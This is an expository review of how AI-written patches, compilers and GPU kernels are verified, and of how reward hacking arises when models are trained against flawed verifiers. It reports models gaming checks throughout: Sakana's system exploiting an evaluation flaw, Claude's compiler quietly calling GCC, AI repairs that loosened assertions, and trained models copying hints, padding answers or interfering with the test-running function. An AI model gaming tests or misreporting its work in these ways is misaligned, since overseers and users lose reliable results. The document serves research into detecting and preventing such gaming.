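Le and colleagues compared three Claude models on the same 112 bugs, using the same agent software each time. The bugs came from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and each bug had a test that the developers had added with their fix.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
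| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The models clearly improved on both measures. Success at stopping crashes rose by 12.5 percentage points and success on the developers' tests rose by 17, although Le and colleagues write that success on the tests rose much more slowly. Their description fits the remaining failures better, since failures to stop the crash fell by more than half while failures on the developers' tests fell by 30 percent. Each model had only one run, so differences of a few points could be chance.

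PatchBench found progress that a crash test alone would have missed. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent software raised the share of solved tasks from 42.3 to 58.2 percent. The share of patches that stopped the original crash rose only from 96.2 to 98.1 percent, because there was little room left to improve.

Some apparent progress may come from better instructions rather than better models. When Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the short program that triggers the crash, the share of its patches for the Go bugs that stopped the crash rose from 69 to 95 percent, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42 to 48 percent.

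In August 2026, the password-manager vendor 1Password published a less favorable result. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* covers six recently disclosed vulnerabilities whose fixes had to change several files, functions or code paths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts to patch them. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

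Of the remaining patches, 26.0 percent fixed the vulnerability without wrongly changing anything else. Another 20.1 percent fixed it but changed unrelated behavior, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9 percent left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or did both. More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile because they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place.

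These averages include prompts that deliberately gave the models false information about the cause or the fix. The rate of clean fixes was 31 percent with only correct information and 15 percent with incorrect information. 1Password had expected more than 67 percent. After publication, critics said 1Password's cost limits and default tool settings might have held the models back. 1Password has released the patches and its testing software so others can check the results. The six vulnerabilities were chosen for their difficulty, so they can't represent ordinary bugs, and success rates varied widely among them.

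CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* made the result look better by giving the overall success rate as 47 percent, a figure that evidently includes patches that changed unrelated behavior. The article also noted that the study had left out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. PatchBench tested that model, which still failed about 40 percent of the tasks.

The studies define success differently, so their results don't form a single trend:

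| Study | Models | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Experts judged the patch correct | 4% |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Passed existing tests and the developers' new tests | 27% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, in the best agent | Stopped related crashes, matched the reference output and passed unit tests | 59% |
| 1Password | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed all known routes of attack without wrongly changing other behavior | 26% |
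| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Passed the developers' new tests | 61% |

Even stopping the crash used to be difficult. *VulnRepairEval*, from September 2025, counted a patch as successful if the original attack no longer worked, and the best of 12 models fixed only five of 23 Python vulnerabilities. The models had only the vulnerable files to work from, without the tools that agents now have.

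### When a different patch is also right

Most of these checks compare a patch with a fix that someone else has chosen, but a different patch may also be right. In `read_name`, the length of the name comes from a single byte, so it can never exceed 255. Enlarging the buffer to 255 bytes would make the overflow impossible. The patched function would then accept a nine-letter name that the original fix rejects, and differential testing would flag this. The larger buffer is correct only if the chat program is supposed to allow such names, which can't be determined from the function alone.

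In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined how often a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is wrong. They studied plausible patches from three older AI tools for ordinary Python bugs, and 29.6 percent behaved differently from the developers' fixes in at least one test. They inspected 77 of these and found that 22 were certainly wrong and four were correct, but they couldn't decide about the other 51. A benchmark that rejected all 77 would catch every wrong patch among them, but it might also reject many correct ones.

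The risk of rejecting a good patch depends on what the check compares. Shen and colleagues point out that AutoPatchBench may reject good patches because it looks at variables in the middle of a run, and two correct programs can reach the same result in different ways. PatchBench compares only the final output. When the researchers inspected all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, every one was wrong. That is a small sample from one agent, but it suggests that comparing outputs does not reject many good patches. PatchBench still accepts some bad patches, and about 7 percent of the Codex patches it accepted left part of the cause unfixed.

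Developers' tests can also reject a correct patch for reasons unrelated to the fix. Le and colleagues found a correct fix for Fiber, a web framework written in Go, that their system had marked as a failure. The model had edited a test file that the developers had also changed, so the system couldn't add the developers' version. Such conflicts affected as many as 32 percent of cases in one full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

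Sometimes the reference fix is wrong. AutoPatchBench and PatchBench both draw on ARVO, a collection of old vulnerabilities and their fixes. For one bug in the graphics library Skia, the fix listed in ARVO only changed how the program interprets the fuzzer's input. The saved input stopped causing a crash, but the bug remained. Shen and colleagues therefore checked every reference fix by hand.

False rejections probably don't explain most of the failures, because people who review patches directly also find many that are wrong. *ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its repair system, using GPT-5-mini, passed SEC-bench's checks on 92.0 percent of 200 tasks. The team's own review found only 58.2 percent of the passing patches correct, compared with 31.3 percent for the strongest competing system. *SoK* (2026) reports a similar problem in the AI Cyber Challenge, the government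 competition for automated bug-finding systems. Reviewers there rejected 38 percent of the Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check, and 16 to 21 percent for the more accurate competition systems.

*DeepDiff* (2026) points out that an engineer fixing a new bug has no reference to compare with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the old one on harmless inputs, which could catch a deleted feature or a rejected valid input. But this comparison can't show what the program should do where the old version was wrong. Before the fix, `range(9.9, '0')` crashed PHP, so the old program had no correct output for that call. The engineer would have had to learn from the documentation that it should return a list of numbers.

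## What can a reference compiler catch?

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Unlike an engineer fixing a new bug, someone writing a new compiler can compare their work with finished versions. C has had competing compilers for decades, and the two main open-source ones, GCC and LLVM's Clang, implement the same published standard. Anyone can therefore write any number of test programs and check whether a new compiler's results match those of an established one.

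The most serious fault such a test can find is a miscompilation, in which the compiler accepts a correct program but, without warning, produces machine code that does something else.

### How compilers check one another

Meta used differential testing to compare patches, and the same method works on compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool for it called Csmith. A test has five steps:

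1. Csmith writes a random C program that ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of the program's global variables.
2. A script compiles the program with two or more compilers, or with one compiler at different optimization settings.
3. The script runs the results and compares the checksums.
4. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the one that disagrees with the rest is probably at fault.
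5. An engineer cuts the program down to a few lines that still cause the difference, then checks what the standard requires.

One bug they found was in the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu 8.04.1. It miscompiled a function that checks whether a signed character holding 1 is greater than an unsigned character holding 255. The function should return 0, for false, but the compiled code returned 1.

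The comparison only works if the test program has a single correct result. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behavior, for which a compiler may produce any result. Writing past the end of an array, as the original `read_name` does with a nine-letter name, is one of them. The extra letter might land in unused space under one compiler and in another variable under a second, so the two programs could print different things even though both compilers were correct. Csmith therefore keeps array indices in bounds, wraps risky arithmetic in functions that check for overflow, and throws away code that its analysis can't show to be safe.

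In three years the Csmith team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. Adding random programs to the GCC and LLVM test suites did not significantly raise coverage of the compilers' code, but the programs exposed bugs that those suites had missed.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler, called Claude's C Compiler (CCC), could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, as well as large programs such as SQLite and FFmpeg. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most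 compiler test suites.

Carlini let each agent choose its next task, while he put most of his own effort into the tests and feedback. He warned that Claude would solve the wrong problem unless the task verifier was "nearly perfect". He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents repeating a mistake. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on every change.

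With a test suite, each agent could work on a different failing test. But the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single huge test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with CCC. If the kernel failed, the script switched some of CCC's files to GCC and tried again, to narrow down the fault. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of CCC, counted 2,844 C files in one standard version of the kernel. If one file were at fault and each attempt ruled out half the remaining files, 12 attempts would find it. Some faults appeared only when CCC compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

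In this setup, GCC supplied parts that Carlini trusted, and the test was whether the whole kernel worked. CCC could still have miscompiled kernel code that never ran during the test.

Carlini also listed CCC's limitations. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so his demonstration used GCC's. CCC also called GCC to compile the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Carlini wrote that Claude "simply cheats here". A test that only checks whether Linux starts would not reveal this, since it passes whichever compiler compiled the code. The project's description, *Claude's C Compiler*, advises against using the code and warns that nobody has validated its correctness.

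### Programs the agents had not seen

Outsiders soon tested CCC with random programs. According to Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, a report on the project's GitHub page showed that CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs. CCC also miscompiled 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, a newer generator from his research group. The 14 percent failure rate on Csmith programs is much higher than CCC's 99 percent pass rate on the test suites would suggest. Csmith's programs are long, so each one gives a compiler many chances to fail, but they were also held out, whereas the agents had spent two weeks working against the test suites.

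Regehr then ran YARPGen on CCC himself. YARPGen predicts what each program it generates should print, so it can find a miscompilation without a second compiler. He reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked the coding agent Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, CCC handled about 200,000 new YARPGen programs overnight without a miscompilation, and then about 200,000 from Csmith.

If a compiler fails on a share *r* of programs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*. After 200,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate is therefore probably below 1.5 in 100,000, but only for the kinds of programs the generator writes.

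Most of the 11 bugs were basic mistakes, often in converting between signed and unsigned numbers. Regehr compared them to the errors of someone who hadn't read the C standard closely. Codex made only one serious mistake, when a reduced program contained undefined behavior. Regehr noticed and discarded the change.

Regehr's result bears on a criticism by Chris Lattner, the compiler engineer who built Clang. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviewed the code and thought that several design choices served to pass tests, where a person would have built something more general. He expected CCC to do poorly beyond its test suite. Regehr had also thought the design might be too specialized to repair, but 11 fixes were enough for the part of C that his tools cover. Lattner may still be right about the rest. The example program in CCC's own instructions failed to compile on new installations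 of Fedora and Ubuntu because CCC did not look in the right folders for two standard header files.

Every generator leaves out some kinds of programs. The 2011 version of Csmith generated no programs with strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, all of which are common in real C. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), who developed YARPGen, point out that other methods found many more bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had almost stopped finding them. *GapForge* (2026) uses a language model to write programs aimed at parts of a compiler that existing tests rarely reach.

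Reusing random programs makes them a weaker check. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, describe another C compiler that AI agents wrote from scratch, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, for $44. They compared it with Clang on 100 Csmith programs. At first it passed 61, failed to compile 29 and miscompiled six, while the other four ran out of time under both compilers. After repairs it passed 93, and the other seven ran out of time under both. Those timeouts are expected, since about a tenth of Csmith's programs seem never to finish. A later version passed the same 93, so the repairs lasted. But all three rounds used the same 100 programs, so the final score is weak evidence of how often the compiler would fail on new ones.

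### What matching output leaves unchecked

Two programs can give the same answers at very different speeds. In *CCC vs GCC*, the database engine SQLite returned correct results when compiled with CCC, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimized GCC code took over two hours, a reported slowdown of 737 times. Nearly all of the extra time came from one query, which took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047.

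The article attributes the 158,000-fold slowdown to inefficient machine code that made each of about a billion steps several times slower. But making every step four times slower makes the whole query only four times slower, however many steps there are. GCC's version also can't have run a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, so it must have used a shortcut, such as an index, that CCC's version didn't. One possible reason is that CCC miscompiled the part of SQLite that decides how to search. If so, comparing the query results wouldn't reveal it.

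Other measurements vary with the program. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found that, on a simulated Turing machine, CCC's code was 12 percent faster than unoptimized GCC code but 2.76 times slower than optimized GCC code. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, reports an average performance loss of more than 70 percent on eight standard benchmark programs. One of the eight crashed every time on an Arm processor.

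The same article gives an example of code with incompatible types that GCC rejects and CCC accepts. Csmith can't find this sort of fault because it generates only valid programs, and the fault is a failure to reject an invalid one.

Excluding undefined behavior also hides some security problems. OpenSSF's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* recommends settings that make a compiler add protections to the finished program, including one that can stop the program after an overflow like the one in `read_name`. CCC accepts different optimization levels but produces identical code for all of them. A compiler that ignored a security setting in the same way would still match GCC on every Csmith program, because the protection matters only when undefined behavior occurs.

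Even a correct compiler can remove a security check. The Csmith team describes a case at Google in which a routine rewrite made a safety check depend on an undefined operation. The language standard allows a compiler to do anything with such an operation, and the compiled code did no checking.

If two compilers make the same mistake, their outputs agree and the test passes. Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. But CCC may not be unrelated to GCC and Clang. Lattner believes Claude learned from the source code of GCC and LLVM and in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. The clean YARPGen run makes shared errors less likely for the programs it covers, because YARPGen does not rely on another compiler for the right answer.

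Matching output also doesn't show whether people can maintain the code. Regehr did not know whether Codex's fixes were good beyond seeming to work, and did not want to study the compiler to find out. For *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an LLVM expert reviewed AI-written repairs to LLVM that had passed every test and found invalid ones. Some only changed an assertion's condition so that it no longer failed. Repairs of miscompilations were generally less likely to be valid than repairs of crashes.

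A mathematical proof can cover programs that nobody has generated. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, wrote computer-checked proofs that its optimizations preserve a program's meaning. The Csmith team used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. They found miscompilations in parts that the proofs did not cover, but none of the optimizer bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested. Another fault arose because the formal description of a processor, which the proofs relied on, left out a limit on the size of a number.

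Proving a whole compiler correct takes a lot of work. Translation validation proves only that one particular output is equivalent to its input. *LLM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) combines language models with the proof checker Lean to do this. When a model translates an existing program into another language, the original program can serve as the reference, as in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026).

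### A sound reference and a faulty comparison

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The system searched for the fastest kernel that produced the same results as the reference code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speed-ups of up to 381 times, but the median across all 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

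Others who analyzed the kernels could not confirm the company's speed-ups. Sakana then issued a correction, which *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes. The system had found ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks, as well as a memory flaw in the evaluation code that "in a number of cases, allowed it to avoid checking for correctness". Sakana apologized, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper.

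There was nothing wrong with PyTorch as a reference, but in those cases the evaluation never properly compared the kernel's results with it.

The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), tested a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark for AI-written GPU code. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the flawed tasks. In some of these tasks the correct results were so small that a wrong answer could fall within the permitted error. KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel that worked only for that configuration could pass. Sakana's replacement benchmark varies the inputs, and the system still achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on it.

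Sakana released about 30,000 kernels from the original project as a "verified" dataset, partly for training other models. Before *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) could compare its own kernels with that archive, it had to screen the archive for cheating. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct. If it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

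## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect verifier?

A model trained on Sakana's kernel archive would also learn from kernels that passed only because the evaluation was faulty. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verifier affects the model more directly, because its results are used to update the model during training.

Lin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Fuzz*, used this method to train a model that writes inputs for fuzzers. They chose ten programs that read structured text, such as the PHP interpreter and the database engine SQLite. Random changes to a database query usually make it invalid, so an ordinary fuzzer has trouble getting past the code that checks syntax. The team started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and repeated four steps:

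1. They picked a decision in a program, such as an `if`, that a known input had reached. They showed the model that input and the code leading to the decision, and asked for a new input that would make the decision go the other way.
2. The model wrote eight answers.
3. A script ran the program on each answer and calculated a reward from the code that ran.
4. The training algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

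An answer earned 2 points if it reversed the decision and 1 point if it reached the decision without reversing it. An answer that never reached the right function earned a fraction of a point, depending on how far it followed the known input's path. In the chat program, that path might run from `receive` through `parse_message` to `read_name`. An answer that reached only `parse_message` would match two of the three functions and earn about 0.67. Without partial credit, the untrained model would usually have earned nothing and had little to learn from.

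After 1,000 training steps, the model's success rate on 1,640 held-out questions rose from 8 to 50 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini, which costs much more to run, scored 35 percent. The team then let several models suggest inputs to a fuzzer for 24 hours per program. The trained model found 23 previously unknown bugs, compared with one for the same model before training and 15 for o4-mini. However, o4-mini covered more code in eight of the ten programs. Developers confirmed or fixed 24 of the 29 bugs found across all the models.

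The trained model did much worse during live fuzzing, where it reversed between 0.8 and 23 percent of the decisions, depending on the program, than on the held-out questions. Every held-out question had a known answer, but the live questions concerned decisions that no input had yet reversed, and some may have been impossible to reverse.

Lin and colleagues guarded against one form of reward hacking. Copying the known input would have earned the model 1 point, half the maximum, so they told it not to and cut the reward for an exact copy to 0.1. They report no other safeguard and no review of the answers that earned rewards. The main results are still credible, because the success rate counts only reversed decisions and the bugs are real. The model also had few opportunities to cheat, because it wrote only the inputs and human experts had written the harnesses.

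Larger models now get similar training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the electronics company Xiaomi trained two models on a mixture of tasks, about 4 percent of them in security. The model receives a program with an old bug from OSS-Fuzz and must write an input that triggers it. Xiaomi rejected CyberGym's before-and-after comparison because incomplete fixes and unrelated changes can make the result wrong. Xiaomi writes that "[e]ither error corrupts the training gradient", meaning that it pushes the model's weights in the wrong direction. Xiaomi's own verifier checks that the crash has the same type and location as the original, though two different overflows in one function could still look the same.

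### From a lucky pass to a habit

In ordinary use, a false acceptance lets through one bad piece of work, which someone may later find and discard. During training, it also makes the model more likely to produce similar work.

Suppose a model is learning to write harnesses, and the verifier can't detect a stand-in for the target function. The model makes eight attempts at a difficult function. Seven fail, and the eighth passes because it contains a stand-in. With 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.125. A common training method subtracts this average from each reward, so the attempt with the stand-in gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Training on this group therefore reinforces only the attempt with the stand-in.

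If seven honest harnesses and one fake all pass on an easy function, all eight rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from the group. A false acceptance therefore has the most influence on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass.

The model uses the same weights to write every harness, so an update after one fake can make stand-ins slightly more likely for other functions too. If the model then writes more fakes and the verifier accepts them, the next updates make stand-ins more likely still. This can happen even if the model has no access to the verifier's code.

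Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, reproduced this feedback without a language model. A simple search program started with a pool of answer templates for arithmetic problems, then repeatedly kept those that scored well and altered them slightly. The verifier had a deliberate bug that let it accept the first number in an answer, even if the final answer was different. By the last round the average reward was 0.967, but a stricter verifier accepted only 15.4 percent of the answers. When the search used the stricter verifier from the start, reward and correctness both ended at 76.2 percent. Ray had made sure the search could find wrong answers that exploited the bug, so the experiment shows how feedback amplifies a flaw but not how easily a model would discover one.

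### When reward rises and correctness falls

Training against a flawed verifier can still improve a model, because correct answers earn rewards too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the harm outweighs the benefit. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the probability of a correct answer is *p*(1 − *q*). Reward always rises in their idealized version of training. Correctness falls at any moment when

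*p* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*).

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers.

For example, if *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 20 percent, the model answers correctly 40 percent of the time. If more training raises *p* by one percentage point, correctness rises by 0.8 points. Each point that *q* rises lowers correctness by 0.5 points, so correctness falls overall if *q* rises by more than about 1.6 points. Someone watching only the reward would see an improvement either way.

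Moya and colleagues also derived what makes *q* grow. Let *g*, *h* and *n* be the directions in which a small change to the model's weights most increases the probability of correct answers, of wrong answers that pass, and of rejected answers. Then *q* grows when

(*h* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) + *q*|*h* − *g*|² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it gets larger as *q* grows, so wrong answers that pass can reinforce themselves. The first term is positive when the changes that help the model avoid rejection also favor wrong answers over correct ones, and negative when they favor correct ones.

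In the simplest case, a model chooses among three fixed answers, one of each kind, and has a separate adjustable score for each. The left side then reduces to 2*q* − 1. The wrong share of accepted answers grows only if it is already more than half, so rare false acceptances would become rarer. A language model instead uses the same weights for many answers and tasks, so a wrong approach that is easy to learn and passes the verifier on many tasks can grow from a much smaller share.

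Their simulations used a simple model with shared weights. When 10 percent of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30 percent, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout.

They then tested Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but was wrong before that, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Before those rounds, the researchers had taught the model to answer correctly half the time and copy the hint the other half, so this example shows an existing bad habit becoming dominant.

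They also proved that the training record alone can't reveal the problem. The record contains the questions, the model's answers and the verifier's verdicts, and it would be identical whether all the accepted answers were right or half of them were wrong. Keeping more of the same data doesn't help, so someone has to add information about correctness from another source, for instance by checking some of the accepted answers.

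### How readily does hacking appear?

Experiments on training models against imperfect verifiers have produced conflicting results. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones went east. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which a verifier would accept if it checked only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and tested the same answer again, because only a real rule would still work.

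Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took this shortcut four times and GPT-5 nano 368 times. GPT-5 mini took it more than 80 times at its highest reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and never at the lowest. Older GPT models never took it. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but they could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Of the three Olmo models known to have been trained this way, two took no shortcuts.

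Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the weak check and one with a stricter check that renamed the trains. The model trained with the weak check improved on both checks until about step 250. After that, its weak-check score kept rising while its strict-check score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the model trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used only one fairly small model and one kind of puzzle.

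Hacking appeared sooner in *Steering RL Training*, an open experiment with Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. A flaw in the setup let the model's code interfere with the function that ran the tests. The prompt named the function but did not say that interference was possible. In every run without a countermeasure, hacked answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps. Before training, the model tried to interfere in 0.09 percent of its answers. Afterward, 79 percent passed only because of interference, and another 14 percent were correct but still included an attempt. The researchers varied the function's name in the final evaluation, so the model had learned something more general than how to interfere with a function of one particular name.

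Hacking attempts in correct answers are good evidence of a habit, because those answers would have passed anyway. Models trained on the same problems without the flaw hacked about 0 percent of the time.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit flawed verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. To study how hacking develops, the research group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of verifier flaw and put hints about the flaws in the problem descriptions. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. That gap overstated the amount of hacking, because many of the answers behind it were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier had missed.

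The most careful of these experiments found no growth. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short programming exercises from MBPP. Some copies got their rewards from the original tests, about three per exercise, and others from a larger set of about 105. Zhang specified the main analysis before collecting the results, used five random seeds for each version, and trained each copy for 400 steps.

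The weaker tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the models trained on them finished only 0.20 points behind on held-out exercises. The likely upper limit on that gap is 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set stayed flat during training. It also didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, though for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

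This happened even though training sometimes rewarded only faulty programs. In about 12 percent of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the larger set. Zhang found that the untrained models already made most of the same errors. Training continued to reward these errors but did not make them more common among the programs that passed. However, the training had little effect of any kind. Scores on held-out MBPP exercises rose by less than three points with either set of tests, so there was little room for a large difference between them.

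### Why the results differ

The best explanation is that hacking grows quickly when one trick works on many tasks. The experiments fit this pattern fairly well:

| Experiment | Does one trick work on every task? | Does the prompt point to the flaw? | What happened to bad passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moya and colleagues | Yes | Yes, it contains a hint to copy | Became nearly all of the passes |
| Helff and colleagues | Yes | No | Grew after about 250 steps |
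| *Steering RL Training* | Yes | Partly, it names the function | Outnumbered correct answers within about 100 steps |
| EleutherAI | No, there are 26 kinds of flaw | Yes, with disguised hints | Grew very slowly |
| Zhang | No, the gaps in the tests differ by exercise | No | Stayed flat |

If listing trains works on one puzzle, it works on all of them, so every reward encourages the same behavior. Zhang's weak tests accepted a different mistake on each exercise, so the rewards had no single trick to reinforce. Even on the exercise where wrong programs kept passing the longest, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another.

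The model also has to try the trick before it can be rewarded for it. In *Steering RL Training*, the rate before training was 0.09 percent, or about one answer in 1,100. If the reported batch size of 256 counts individual answers, an attempt would have turned up about once every four steps. A quick test of the model could miss a trick that rare, but it would still come up often enough for training to reinforce it.

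A hint in the prompt can help a model find a way to exploit the verifier, but it isn't enough. EleutherAI's prompts contained hints, and its models still learned to exploit the verifier slowly. The models may not have recognized the hints, which were written to look like ordinary specifications, logs or error messages. They did hack when told to look for flaws.

Problem difficulty also affects how often models take shortcuts. Helff and colleagues counted 458 in the harder half of their puzzles and 40 in the easier half. When a model can rarely solve a problem as intended, a shortcut may be its only way to earn a reward.

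The model family is a weaker explanation, because Qwen 3 models hacked quickly in one experiment and slowly in another. But EleutherAI did find a difference between families when it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found one in about 35 percent of cases. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

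No experiment changed all these factors one at a time, so the pattern in the table could have another cause. The experiments also used different batch sizes and learning rates, which makes their step counts hard to compare. All the trained models were small by current standards.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) came closest to isolating one factor, by keeping the task the same and changing the verifier. A 4-billion-parameter model read requests to use software tools, for example to send data to an outside address, and explained why a security policy allowed or blocked each one. The policies were small enough for a computer to determine exactly which facts about the request had settled each decision, so the researchers could calculate the true quality of every explanation while rewarding the model with a flawed score.

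The model started with a true score of 0.731 out of 1. After 150 steps with the exact reward, it averaged 0.871. The flawed verifiers had different effects:

- One checked whether the facts in the explanation were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667.
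- Another checked only whether the model had said "allow" or "block" correctly. The model almost always had, so nearly all its answers earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps taught it nothing. Its true score ended at 0.714.
- Random errors in reading the explanations weakened the lesson without teaching a particular trick.
- Some inaccurate verifiers, including one that used a language model as a judge, did no clear harm because they still tended to rank better explanations above worse ones.

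Padding is another trick that works on every task. Training against the verifier that ignored irrelevant facts caused harm again in all ten repeat runs. The harm varied in size and was clear in seven of the runs.

A verifier's overall error rate is a poor guide to what training will do, because it doesn't distinguish random errors, which partly cancel out, from systematic errors, which reward the same wrong answer every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that on a simple task, different patterns of systematic error could slow learning, stop it early or make performance collapse, and that the overall error rate did not predict which would happen.

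### Three causes of a bad pass

A verifier can pass bad work for three different reasons:

- **An honest mistake that the test missed.** A programmer fixing `read_name` might write `n >= sizeof name` instead of `n > sizeof name`. The patch stops the overflow but also rejects valid names of exactly eight letters, and tests with only shorter names would not notice.
- **A shortcut that the test permits.** The patch that rejects every message belongs here, along with the lists of trains, the copied hints and the padded explanations. The verifier ran as its designers intended, but it didn't check everything they wanted.
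- **Interference with the grader.** The submitted work changes the tests, the software that runs them or the record of the result, so the verdict no longer depends on whether the work is good. *Steering RL Training* is the clearest example among these experiments.

Training is most likely to turn shortcuts and interference into habits, because a model can repeat them from task to task. Honest mistakes usually depend on the details of each problem, so they are less likely to become habits, but a model may keep making them because the reward doesn't discourage them.

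It can be hard to tell the causes apart by looking only at the finished work. Zhang reviewed 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test set. After several revisions to the review rules, the share judged definitely wrong fell from 68.84 to 47.57 percent. For most of the others, the larger test set was at fault. For example, it rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise did not allow. A targeted scan found no signs of deliberate hacking, so the false acceptances in Zhang's study seem to have resulted from honest mistakes.

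The model's intent is even harder to judge. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list of names as a logical rule, and Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged it to hide the shortcut. But the task asked for a rule, so the model may just have been following the required format.

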